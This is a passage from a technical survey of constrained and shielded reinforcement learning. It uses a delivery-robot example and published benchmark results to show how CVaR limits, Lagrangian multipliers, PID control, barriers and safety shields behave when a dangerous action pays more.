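### Limits on the worst outcomes

One option is to limit the average of the worst outcomes instead of the average of them all. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the standard definition of conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. For a total cost Z and a share ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1,

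CVaR_ε(Z) = the expected value of Z over the worst share ε of outcomes

and the safety constraint is CVaR_ε(Z) ≤ β, where β (beta) is the limit. With ε at 1%, the robot that causes minor injuries has a CVaR of 1, because every trip in its worst 1% costs 1. The robot that causes disasters has a CVaR of 5, because one in 20 of its worst trips costs 100. A limit of 2 would accept the first and reject the second.

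When the only outcomes are "accident" and "no accident", a CVaR limit is a tighter limit on the average. If the accident probability p is smaller than ε, the CVaR is p/ε. If the city applies its limit of 0.05 to the worst 10% of trips, p can be at most 0.005. With a tunnel reward of 10, the robot then splits its trips equally between the footpath and the road and earns 5 instead of 6.84. A high enough tunnel reward still leads the robot to use the tunnel. With a reward of 100, it does so on 2.5% of trips and earns 6.4 instead of 28.

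Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. This is a value-at-risk constraint, and it ignores how far past the threshold the cost goes. They find that CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted violation rate is small, which is unsurprising, since 100 episodes contain only one from the worst 1%. Their own method uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean μ (mu) and the standard deviation σ (sigma):

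P(Z ≥ μ + a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + a²), for any a > 0

For 1,000 trips with a 5% accident rate, the mean number of accidents is 50 and the variance is 47.5. The inequality puts the chance of 70 or more accidents at no more than 10.6%, but the actual chance is under 0.5%. An agent that relies on such a bound will therefore reject some policies that are within the limit and give up the reward they would have earned.

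In practice, reward doesn't always fall, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy that their limit allows. In two environments tested in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), an algorithm with a CVaR limit on the worst half of outcomes earned more reward and caused less harm than a standard algorithm with an average limit.

### Limits on every step

A limit on total cost lets the agent save up its allowance for the moment when danger pays most. The alternative is to require, at every step h,

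E[c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ κ_h

where s_h and a_h are the state and action at that step and κ_h is the step's own limit.

Suppose a shift has ten trips, and the reward for using the tunnel is 100 on one trip and 10 on each of the others. With a limit of 0.5 expected accidents for the whole shift, the robot always uses the tunnel on the valuable trip, and its total reward is about 158. With a limit of 0.05 on each trip, it uses the tunnel only 25% of the time on that trip, and its total reward is about 90. The expected number of accidents is 0.5 in both cases, so the per-trip limit greatly reduces the reward here without making the shift safer on average. However, it does prevent the robot from taking most of its risk on a single high-reward trip.

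Wachi and colleagues also describe a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. This limit is hard for algorithms to handle directly, so some limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability, so keeping it under the limit keeps the probability under the limit too. This can be too strict, because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times instead of once.

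### Limits that must hold with probability one

The strictest version replaces the average with the requirement that P(Z ≤ κ) = 1, which means the limit holds "almost surely". With κ at zero, the robot must always take the footpath, for a reward of 4. No other limit in this section keeps the robot out of the tunnel however large the tunnel's reward is. This limit also rules out the road, and at a tunnel reward of 100 the robot earns 4 instead of the 28 it could earn under the 5% limit. Wachi and colleagues also observe that such limits usually increase safety and reduce reward.

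The result depends on κ being zero. Suppose the city instead requires that, with probability one, the robot has at most one accident per ten-trip shift. At a tunnel reward of 100, the best policy is to take the tunnel until an accident happens and the footpath after that. The robot then has one accident in 89% of shifts and never has two. If the city only limited the average to one accident per shift, the robot could have two or more in about 26% of shifts.

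A limit of zero has a more basic problem. If the footpath had even a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, no policy would satisfy the limit. Oh and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the agent starts in a region where some action always keeps it safe, and that a filter can replace any action that would take it out of that region. Engineers would then have to specify the conditions under which the guarantee applies.

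Sootla and colleagues enforce a probability-one limit by including the agent's remaining allowance in its state. Each harmful step reduces the allowance, and in theory the agent receives an infinite penalty once it exceeds the limit. In a test where an agent had to swing up a pendulum, three learning algorithms adapted in this way stayed within the limit in every evaluation run, while algorithms with average limits sometimes broke it. In a harder navigation task, the adapted agents broke the limit in a few runs and received less reward on average than the agents with average limits, which broke it regularly. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of outcomes did fairly well in navigation but left a significant number of violations, and it failed on a robot-arm task. The allowance method doesn't prevent violations during training.

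A learning algorithm can't use an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues replaced it with a finite one. In the double-pendulum experiments the penalty was 200, while the ordinary cost of a step was between 0 and 1. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased them again, probably because such large numbers disrupt the learning. With a finite penalty, a large enough reward can again make breaking the limit worthwhile.

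## Penalties and learned multipliers

A cost limit defines which policies are acceptable, but a learning algorithm must still find the best of them. Most algorithms do this by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. If the penalty per unit of cost is λ (lambda), the agent maximises V_r(π) − λV_c(π), which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single score. The designer can fix λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, in advance or let the algorithm learn it.

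### A fixed penalty works up to a certain reward

Suppose the operator deducts 30 for every accident. On average, a footpath trip still scores 4, a road trip scores 6 − 0.01 × 30 = 5.7, and a tunnel trip scores 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4. The robot takes the road every time and causes 10 accidents in 1,000 trips. But if the tunnel's reward rises above 11.7, a tunnel trip scores more than 5.7, and the robot takes the tunnel every time. Accidents rise from 10 to 200 in 1,000 trips, although the tunnel is no more dangerous than before.

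A larger penalty moves the jump to a higher reward, at a price.

| Penalty per accident | Route at tunnel reward 10 | Reward per trip, before penalties | Robot always takes the tunnel if its reward exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tunnel | 10 | 7.9 |
| 30 | Road | 6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | Road | 6 | 25 |
| 480 | Footpath | 4 | 100 |

A penalty of 480 is enough to keep the robot within the 5% limit for tunnel rewards of up to 100, but it also makes the robot avoid the road. If the tunnel's reward turns out to be 10, the robot earns 4 per trip when it could have earned 6.84 within the limit. A designer who doesn't know how large the reward will be can't choose a penalty that suits both cases.

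In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues included an agent, PPOCost, that loses 1 point of reward for each unit of cost. It stayed within the cost limit of 25 in seven of the eight tasks at the first difficulty level, three at the second and two at the third. In Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal past hazards, its cost rose from 151 at the first level to 418 at the third. These results show how poorly one penalty carries over to a different task, though they aren't a clean test of a growing incentive.

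### The multiplier that meets the limit

Under the 5% limit, the robot should split its trips between road and tunnel when the tunnel's reward is 10. It will only be willing to do this if the two routes score the same after the penalty:

6 − 0.01λ = 10 − 0.2λ, so λ = 4/0.19 ≈ 21

With a lower multiplier the robot always takes the tunnel, and with a higher one it never does. At a tunnel reward of 100, the best policy mixes the footpath and the tunnel, so the condition becomes 4 = 100 − 0.2λ, which gives λ = 480. The required multiplier keeps rising as the tunnel's reward rises.

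The multiplier also measures how much more the robot could earn if one more accident were allowed, which is about 21 at λ = 21. It rises as the limit tightens. If the city allowed only 5 accidents in 1,000 trips, the robot would be choosing between footpath and road, and the multiplier would be 200. Tomilin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an agent with a learned multiplier under cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward far more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

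### Learning takes longer when danger pays more

The standard Lagrangian method finds the multiplier by trial and error. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent improves its policy, using reward minus λ times cost as its score.
2. The algorithm runs the policy and measures its average cost, V_c.
3. The algorithm replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(V_c − κ)), where η is a step size.

If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty goes up. If it stays below, the penalty comes down, but never below zero.

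Suppose η is 10, λ starts at zero, and the robot immediately switches to the best route for the current λ. At first it always takes the tunnel. Its accident rate of 0.2 is 0.15 over the limit, so each update raises λ by 1.5. With a tunnel reward of 10, the robot keeps taking the tunnel for 15 updates, until λ reaches 22.5. With a reward of 100, λ has to reach 480, which takes 320 updates. If the robot makes 100 trips between updates, it has about 300 accidents with the smaller reward and 6,400 with the larger one before it first takes another route.

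This difference follows from the update rule. Since λ is η times the sum of all past excesses over the limit, the total excess needed to reach a multiplier λ* is λ*/η. A higher reward for the dangerous action takes a larger multiplier to outweigh, so the agent has to cause more harm first. It can therefore be very dangerous while it learns, even if it will eventually respect the limit.

A larger step size shortens this period. With η at 100, the robot leaves the tunnel after 32 updates instead of 320. But a very large step overshoots. With η at 10,000 and a tunnel reward of 10, a single update raises λ from 0 to 1,500, and the robot spends three rounds on the footpath before λ falls back to zero. Its average reward per trip is 5.5 instead of 6.84.

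Starting with a high multiplier avoids the early accidents, because the robot starts on the footpath and λ then comes down. But with λ starting at 500 and η at 10, the robot needs 600 updates before it first takes the road.

The penalty can also grow by a percentage. P3O, one of the algorithms in CRAX, multiplies its penalty by 1.1 after a violation and by 0.9 otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues started the penalty at 0.01 and capped it at 50. Without the cap, the robot's penalty would pass 21 after about 80 updates and 480 after about 113, so the much larger incentive would add only 33 updates. But the cap means that the robot would take the tunnel on every trip once the tunnel's reward exceeded 15.5, however long it trained.

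All these calculations assume that the city records every accident. If it records only half of them, the multiplier settles where the recorded rate is 5% and the true rate is 10%. If it records none, the multiplier stays at zero. If the tunnel reward is overestimated, the multiplier has to rise further to offset the excess.

### Oscillation and PID control

When the robot first leaves the tunnel at a reward of 10, λ is 22.5. On the road its accident rate is 0.04 below the limit, so each update lowers λ by 0.4. After four rounds λ is 20.9, and the robot returns to the tunnel for one round. It keeps switching this way, and over 19 rounds it spends 15 on the road and four in the tunnel, which is the 21% tunnel share that the best policy requires.

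The average of the policies during training is right, but none of the individual policies is. If the operator stops training during a tunnel round, the finished robot takes the tunnel every time and has an accident on one trip in five.

In larger problems, the agent changes its policy gradually, and the multiplier lags behind. It keeps rising while the agent is over the limit, even if the agent is already improving, so the penalty is too high by the time the agent meets the limit. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a source of instability that would remain even with perfect measurements. For a fixed policy, solving exactly for the best multiplier up to some maximum gives zero whenever the agent is under the limit and the maximum whenever it is over. Updating the multiplier in small steps softens this jump but also causes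 the lag.

PID control, a standard method in engineering, sets the multiplier from three terms:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (recent rise in cost)

with λ again kept at or above zero. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The integral term on its own is the ordinary Lagrangian method, with K_I as the step size. The proportional term reacts at once to a violation and disappears when the violation does. The derivative term reacts while the cost is still climbing.

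PID control can dampen the swings but doesn't remove the effect of a larger incentive. Once the agent settles at the limit, the current excess and the rise in cost are both zero, so the integral term supplies the whole multiplier, λ*. If the integral term started at zero and λ was never cut off at zero, the past excesses add up to a net λ*/K_I. This total is about 23 times as large at a tunnel reward of 100 as at a reward of 10.

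Fan and colleagues do not use a learned multiplier. They first remove from the reward gradient the part that points along the cost gradient. The remainder is the first component of the step, and it raises reward without changing cost, at least for small steps. They then add a second component that moves the cost towards the limit, from above or below. For a robot that always takes the footpath, the first component, given as changes in the shares of road and tunnel, is about (1.70, −0.08) at a tunnel reward of 10 and about (−2.79, 0.14) at a reward of 100. At the higher reward, a robot already using the road and the tunnel would therefore shift trips from the road to the footpath and the tunnel. A higher reward changes the direction of the step without adding accidents. This depends on small steps and on accurate gradients, which the agent has to estimate. Fan and colleagues report that, on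 one navigation task, their method earned more reward and kept the cost closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with.

### Penalties that start before the limit

An ordinary multiplier starts to rise only after the agent has broken the limit. Several recent methods apply some pressure earlier.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier, a penalty that gets steeper as the agent approaches the limit. If g = V_c(π) − κ, so that g is negative within the limit, the penalty is

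- −(1/τ) log(−g) when g ≤ −1/τ²
- a straight line of slope τ beyond that point

where τ (tau) is a setting. They add the straight line because the slope of the logarithm becomes infinite at the limit, which would make training unstable. They also give the agent a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect its cost when it is close to the limit.

The slope of the barrier acts as the multiplier, and it never exceeds τ. With τ at 30 and a tunnel reward of 10, the barrier alone keeps the robot to about 48 accidents in 1,000 trips, just under the limit of 50. Once the tunnel reward exceeds 11.7, the reward for each extra accident is greater than 30, and the robot takes the tunnel every time. A fixed penalty of 30 has the same threshold, but the barrier makes the approach to the limit smoother.

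Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward the agent for staying below the limit. In their algorithm, IP3O, the deduction is a fixed factor times

- x when x ≥ 0
- α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

where x is the estimated cost minus the limit. Below the limit the deduction is negative, so it acts as a bonus. The bonus levels off, because an agent that kept earning more for extra safety might give up on its task. The setting α (alpha) controls how large the bonus can get and how far below the limit the agent feels a pull.

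Hazra and colleagues prove a theorem that requires the fixed factor to be at least as large as the optimal multiplier. For the robot, a factor of 30 is enough at a tunnel reward of 10 but not at 100, where it would have to be at least 480. The theorem also states that the agent then finds the best policy under the original limit, but this claim is too strong. With a factor of 30, α at 0.05 and a tunnel reward of 10, the robot's best policy causes about 32 accidents in 1,000 trips and earns 6.47, compared with 50 accidents and 6.84 at the true optimum, because the bonus for safety pushes the accident rate below the limit. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge such a loss elsewhere in the paper and derive a bound on it.

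Yu and colleagues' method, SDLA, computes a new multiplier from each batch of episodes. It adds the average cost to a second average weighted toward the highest-scoring episodes, and the multiplier becomes positive when this sum exceeds the limit. If all episodes have the same cost, the multiplier becomes positive when that cost exceeds half the limit. If the most rewarding episodes are also the most harmful, it becomes positive at a lower average cost, which is useful when the dangerous option is tempting.

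SDLA doesn't accumulate past excesses, so its multiplier can change quickly, but it also stops growing if the violation stays the same. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Yu and colleagues prove that the final excess over the limit is at most V, where

V² + σV = Δ/β

provided that the cap on the multiplier is high enough. Here σ (sigma) is how far some known safe policy stays below the limit, Δ (delta) is how much more than that policy the agent could possibly earn, and β sets the strength of the response. Taking the footpath as the safe policy and ignoring a small bonus for randomness, Δ is 6 at a tunnel reward of 10 and 96 at a reward of 100. To guarantee at most one extra accident in 100 trips, β would have to be 10,000 in the first case and 160,000 in the second. This is a worst-case bound, but it weakens as the incentive grows.

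### How often trained agents stay within the limit

Besides ordinary PPO, Tomilin and colleagues trained seven cost-aware agents on the CRAX tasks. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, repeated each run with ten random seeds, and measured the final policy over 128 episodes. The table shows on how many of the eight tasks each agent's average cost was below the limit of 25.

| Agent | Treatment of cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
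|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOLag | Learned multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | Small policy updates with a bound on cost | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| PPOSauté | Remaining allowance included in the state | 3 | 2 | 1 |

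The learned multiplier did best, with 23 of 24 results within the limit and the other at 25.3. Five of PPOPID's results exceeded the limit, also by small amounts, and its highest cost was 26.5.

Many of these tasks are tempting. In 19 of the 24 settings, PPO broke the limit and earned more than every agent that stayed within it, although in three of them the difference was 7% or less. The temptation was strongest in Velocity, the running task with a simulated humanoid. At the second level, PPO earned 5,966 with a cost of 1,245, while the best agent within the limit earned 1,786. There was no sign of temptation in Goal at the second and third levels, where some agents within the limit earned more than twice as much as PPO.

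PPOLag's safety record partly reflects how little reward it pursued. It had the highest reward among the safe agents in only two settings. In the hardest version of Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk without using four of its feet, PPOLag kept its cost at 1.4 by forgoing all reward. The other agents that stayed within the cost limit got almost no reward there either.

Agents can also do harm during training that their final results don't show. At the first level, Tomilin and colleagues tracked PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS throughout training. In Velocity, all four ended within the limit, but only FOCOPS never exceeded it, and it barely learned to run. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. In the two tasks where PPO was safe anyway, none of the four ever exceeded the limit. PPOPID exceeded the limit less than PPOLag in every task where either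 exceeded it, as one would expect if PID control reduces overshooting.

Yu and colleagues tested SDLA on HASARD, a set of six video-game tasks in which the agent sees only the screen. Each task has three levels, and the cost limit is 5 or 50 depending on the task. SDLA's average cost was within the limit in all 18 settings, compared with nine for PPOPID and three for PPOLag. PPOLag did much worse here than in CRAX, but it exceeded the limit by less than 15% in 14 of its 15 failures. An agent that aims exactly at the limit will often end up slightly over it, whereas SDLA aims lower. The comparison also uses five new runs of SDLA but three archived runs of each other method.

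At HASARD's third level, an agent with a fixed penalty was too reckless in one task, where it reached almost four times the safety limit, and too cautious in another, where it earned essentially no reward.

Precipice Plunge, at the same level, is a clear case of temptation. PPO scored 487 with a cost of 894, SDLA scored 95 with a cost of 37, and human players averaged 105 with a cost of 22. In Armament Burden, PPO scored lower than SDLA at every level, so SDLA's low cost doesn't show that it can avoid a dangerous policy that scores higher. The first level of Volcanic Venture looks tempting only when the trained agents are compared with each other, because human players stayed within the limit and outscored PPO by 57 to 52.

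Yu and colleagues also looked at behaviour during training, in separate running tasks with a cost limit of 25. A four-legged robot trained with PPO earned a reward of 5,978 at a cost of 958. PPOLag and SDLA both earned about 3,200 within the limit, but PPOLag exceeded the limit in 38.7% of training updates and SDLA in 6.7%. A simpler version of SDLA that always began penalising at half the limit exceeded it in 24.8% of updates. Starting early therefore explains only part of the improvement, and adapting to the current cost also matters.

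Yang and colleagues tested their barrier on four running tasks, with six random seeds each. They set each limit to half the cost of an agent trained without a limit, which makes a conflict between speed and safety likely. Their method met all four limits, with costs at 94% to 97% of the limit. Only one of the six rival methods also met all four. It uses adaptive penalties and earned 17% to 29% less reward. A method with an older type of barrier earned more reward than theirs in two tasks but exceeded the limit in both.

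IP3O's results depend on α. Hazra and colleagues used a limit of 25 and set α to 0.5 for running tasks, 0.1 for one set of navigation tasks and 1 for another. With α at 0.1, the agent earned more but often broke the limit. In two running tasks where they varied α, the agent complied well at 0.5, again broke the limit often at 0.1, and improved little further at higher values.

Like CRAX, the other benchmarks don't vary the reward for the dangerous behaviour on its own. Together, the results show that learned multipliers can restrain an agent even when the dangerous behaviour earns a large reward, provided the harm is measured and training is long. They don't test the prediction that the harm done before the agent learns restraint grows with that reward.

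### Constrained training of large models

Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt. To score each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

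*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a multiplier to this procedure is more complicated than it seems. The paper's method normalises reward and cost separately before combining them, whereas the obvious approach computes reward minus λ times cost for each answer and then normalises the total.

For example, suppose the robot makes a group of ten trips, five by footpath and five through the tunnel, and has one accident. The standard deviation of the cost is 0.3. The standard deviation of the reward is 3 if the tunnel's reward is 10, and 48 if it is 100.

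| Tunnel reward | Multiplier needed to favour the footpath, combined score | Multiplier needed, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 100 | 480 | 3 |

With separate normalisation, a tunnel trip gets +1 for reward and a footpath trip gets −1, whether the tunnel's reward is 10 or 100. The scores depend only on how rewards compare within the group, so the larger reward no longer outweighs the penalty. With more than two routes, the size of a reward can affect the scores, but a single very large reward still has a limited effect.

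This changes the problem being solved, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The separately normalised score isn't the original reward minus a penalty, and the exchange rate between reward and harm depends on what the group contains. The method is particularly weak on rare harms. A group with five tunnel trips has a 33% chance of containing no accident, in which case its cost scores are all the same and give no reason to avoid the tunnel.

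Girgis and colleagues argue for separate normalisation because it makes the multipliers more stable. With a combined score, changing one multiplier changes the standard deviation that divides everything else, so raising the penalty for one kind of harm can weaken the effective penalty for another. They tested this in a grid world with lava tiles and a battery that runs down, limiting violations of each rule to 1% and training for 512,000 episodes. Separate normalisation gave more stable learning. They also report better compliance in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

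*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the method to a robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The model trains inside a learned video simulator, which avoids real collisions. A second network predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step, and the method sets a limit of 0.2 on the average of the 16 highest probabilities. In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object, the arm completed 53.25% of its attempts without a collision, compared with 45% for the best rival method. When the obstacles were further away, along the arm's path, the figures were 49.62% and 49.50%.

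These tasks only partly tempt the agent to collide, because collisions can also knock the target away or block the arm. On one task, holding the multiplier fixed raised overall success from 60% to 68% but lowered collision-free success from 48% to 46%. That fits a conflict between success and safety, though the drop in collision-free success is small.

The starting value of the multiplier had a much larger effect on the same task. Collision-free success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and with a step size of 0.05 the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update. In such short runs, a learned multiplier behaves much like a fixed penalty. If it starts at 0.6, it is still at least 0.4 after 20 updates, even if the model never comes near an obstacle.

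## Shields that block unsafe actions

Cost limits and penalties change what the agent tries to achieve. A shield, also called a safety filter, blocks the agent's unsafe actions instead, so the agent can go on maximising reward alone. A perfect shield works however large the reward grows, because it doesn't have to outweigh the reward, but a shield with errors can fail badly when the dangerous option has the highest reward.

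### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield automatically for a learning agent. The designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment that keeps only the details relevant to the rule. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the battery never runs out inside a tunnel". According to 2022 lecture slides from KTH, a Swedish university, an algorithm then converts the rule and the model into automata, which are machines with a finite number of states, and combines them into a game. The agent's side wins if the system only ever visits safe states.

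One can solve such a game by working backwards. Suppose the delivery robot needs three units of charge to get through a one-way tunnel. The algorithm first removes the forbidden state, which is being stranded in the tunnel. It then removes the state of having just entered with two units, because the robot can no longer avoid being stranded. It keeps removing any state in which every action could lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The robot can stay safe indefinitely from any remaining state, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep it in one of these states. The shield would therefore stop a robot with two units of charge from entering the tunnel.

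The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns or what the reward includes, so it can block a harm that the reward omits if the designer included that harm in the rule. For Alshiekh and colleagues, the main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. In all their experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most the shield improved learning. That advantage can last only if breaking the rule doesn't increase the reward, because otherwise a well-trained unshielded agent would eventually get more reward.

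### Masking, replacement and risk thresholds

A masking shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the resulting policy as

π_shielded(a | s) = π(a | s) × S(s, a) / Z

where S(s, a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a blocked one, and Z is the total probability that the original policy gave to permitted actions. A replacement shield lets the agent choose freely and then swaps an unsafe choice for a fallback action.

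The difference between a mask and a replacement shield matters for an agent that learned without a shield. Under Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1, the robot chose the tunnel on 98% of trips. If a mask blocks the tunnel, the robot takes the road on 88% of trips and the footpath on 12%, for an average reward of 5.76. If a replacement shield turns every tunnel choice into a footpath trip, the robot takes the footpath on 98% of trips, and its average reward is only 4.04. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that adding a replacement shield at deployment can cause this loss.

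A better fallback reduces the loss. Pranger and Könighofer suggest, among other options, the permitted action with the highest estimated value, which here is the road. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, while masking requires one that accepts a mask. However, Pranger and Könighofer note that replacement can bias what the agent learns, because the agent sees the consequences of an action it didn't choose.

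Often no useful action is perfectly safe, so a probabilistic shield permits any action whose risk is no higher than a threshold δ (delta). Pranger and Könighofer define the risk as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones. The robot can use only the footpath when δ is zero, but raising δ to 5% also lets it use the road, though not the tunnel.

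The shield is stricter than a 5% limit on expected harm, which lets the robot take the tunnel on about a fifth of its trips. With the shield, the robot takes the road every time and has 10 accidents in 1,000 trips instead of 50. If the tunnel's reward is 100, however, the robot earns 6 per trip with the shield and 28 under the 5% limit.

Risk can still build up over many decisions. The shield checks each action separately, on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but a reward-seeking agent won't do that. At a threshold of 5%, the robot could take a route with a 4% accident risk on every trip. Over ten trips, it would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one accident.

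### Why the forbidden reward doesn't matter to a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter costs no reward beyond what the safety rule itself costs. Let F be the set of failure states, and let Ω* (omega star) be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid F forever. An action is safe in a state if every possible next state lies in Ω*. The filter φ (phi) takes a state s and a proposed action a, and returns the action that the agent carries out. It is perfect if, for every state in Ω*,

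- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes
- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe

The first condition prevents failures, and the second prevents unnecessary interference. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's probabilities and rewards don't change over time. It then makes three claims:

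- The agent never leaves Ω*, even at the start of training.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return available to any policy that never fails.

The proof of the third claim treats the filter as part of the environment. Without a filter, the best value of a state under the safety rule satisfies

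V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. With the filter, the agent may propose anything, and the equation becomes

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ now follows from the filtered action. As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because every unsafe proposal becomes a safe action and every safe proposal stays as it is. The two maxima are therefore equal. With discounting, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal as well.

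The reward for a forbidden action appears in neither equation. An agent that proposes the tunnel receives the reward for the route it actually takes. The theorem itself allows no accidents, which would leave the robot only the footpath. But each trip is a separate problem, so the same reasoning applies to a shield with a 5% threshold that replaces the tunnel with the road. Proposing the footpath then earns 4, and proposing either the road or the tunnel earns 6, whether the tunnel's own reward is 10 or a million. The shield can therefore stay the same as the tunnel's reward grows, whereas a penalty has to grow with it to keep the robot out.

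Oh and colleagues say the theorem corrects the belief that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. But the belief is partly right, because the safety rule itself can reduce performance, as it does for a robot confined to the footpath.

### Filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. The exact method for computing a perfect filter doesn't scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 or 72, so they trained a neural network as a fallback driver and used it in two approximate filters. The value filter uses a learned estimate of how safe the situation is. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback driver, and permits the action only if the car can safely come to a stop.

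They compared the filters with SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and CPO, which limits safety violations on average. In one task, a car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. In five runs of each task, with 100,000 training steps for the goal and 150,000 for the circle, the rollout filter had no violations. The value filter had some, but fewer than SAC or CPO. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with SAC or CPO.

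The violation counts cover only the training of the driver that pursues the task. The fallback driver had already trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task driver. An agent also had little to gain from hitting the wall, which makes the equal rewards less surprising. The circle lies inside the wall, unlike the circles in the tempting tasks described earlier, and SAC's episodes ended at the first violation, which cut off all further reward. The experiments therefore hardly test the case where breaking the rule earns more reward.

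### What happens when the shield is wrong

Suppose the shield's model estimates the tunnel's accident risk at 4% when it is really 20%. The 5% threshold then permits the tunnel, and the robot takes it on every trip because it has the highest reward. Accidents rise from 10 to 200 in 1,000 trips. A shield with a fixed model would keep permitting the tunnel, whereas a learned multiplier would respond to the accidents if someone recorded them.

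Such errors are more dangerous than their frequency suggests. Suppose an engineer estimates each route's risk from 20 test trips. A tunnel with a 20% risk has a 7% chance of causing at most one accident in those trips, which would put its estimated risk at 5% or less. In a city with 20 such tunnels, there is a 76% chance that the shield allows at least one of them. The robot will then use a dangerous tunnel on every trip, even though the shield correctly blocks about 93% of such tunnels on average.

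Reward maximisation leads the robot to the shield's errors on high-reward routes. If the shield wrongly permits a dangerous route with a low reward, the error has no effect because the robot doesn't take that route. A larger reward also makes more distant errors worth reaching. If the only wrongly permitted tunnel requires a detour with a penalty of 5, the robot takes the road when the tunnel's reward is 10, but takes the tunnel when its reward is 100. The optimizer's curse works in the same way, with errors about value instead of risk.

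*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* points out that an inaccurate shield can also discard the best safe action. The agent then earns less reward.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of reward leading an agent into danger that its shield fails to block. The shield calculates risk over a limited number of future steps and normally permits a risk of up to 5%. In the Crossroads environment, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. The table gives averages over 100 runs for different lengths of lookahead.

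| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe episodes | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, an agent with a shield that looked 75 steps ahead earned a reward of 9.57 and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as an agent with no shield, so the shield gave no protection. The unshielded agent lost reward for each violation, but its more frequent gains outweighed the penalty.

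The trade-off is more gradual in Gravity. Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5%. The adaptive shield with 100 steps of lookahead, which had to estimate the probabilities, was similarly safe, but the agent earned only 8.27, less than half as much as with the true probabilities.

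### Shields for unknown environments

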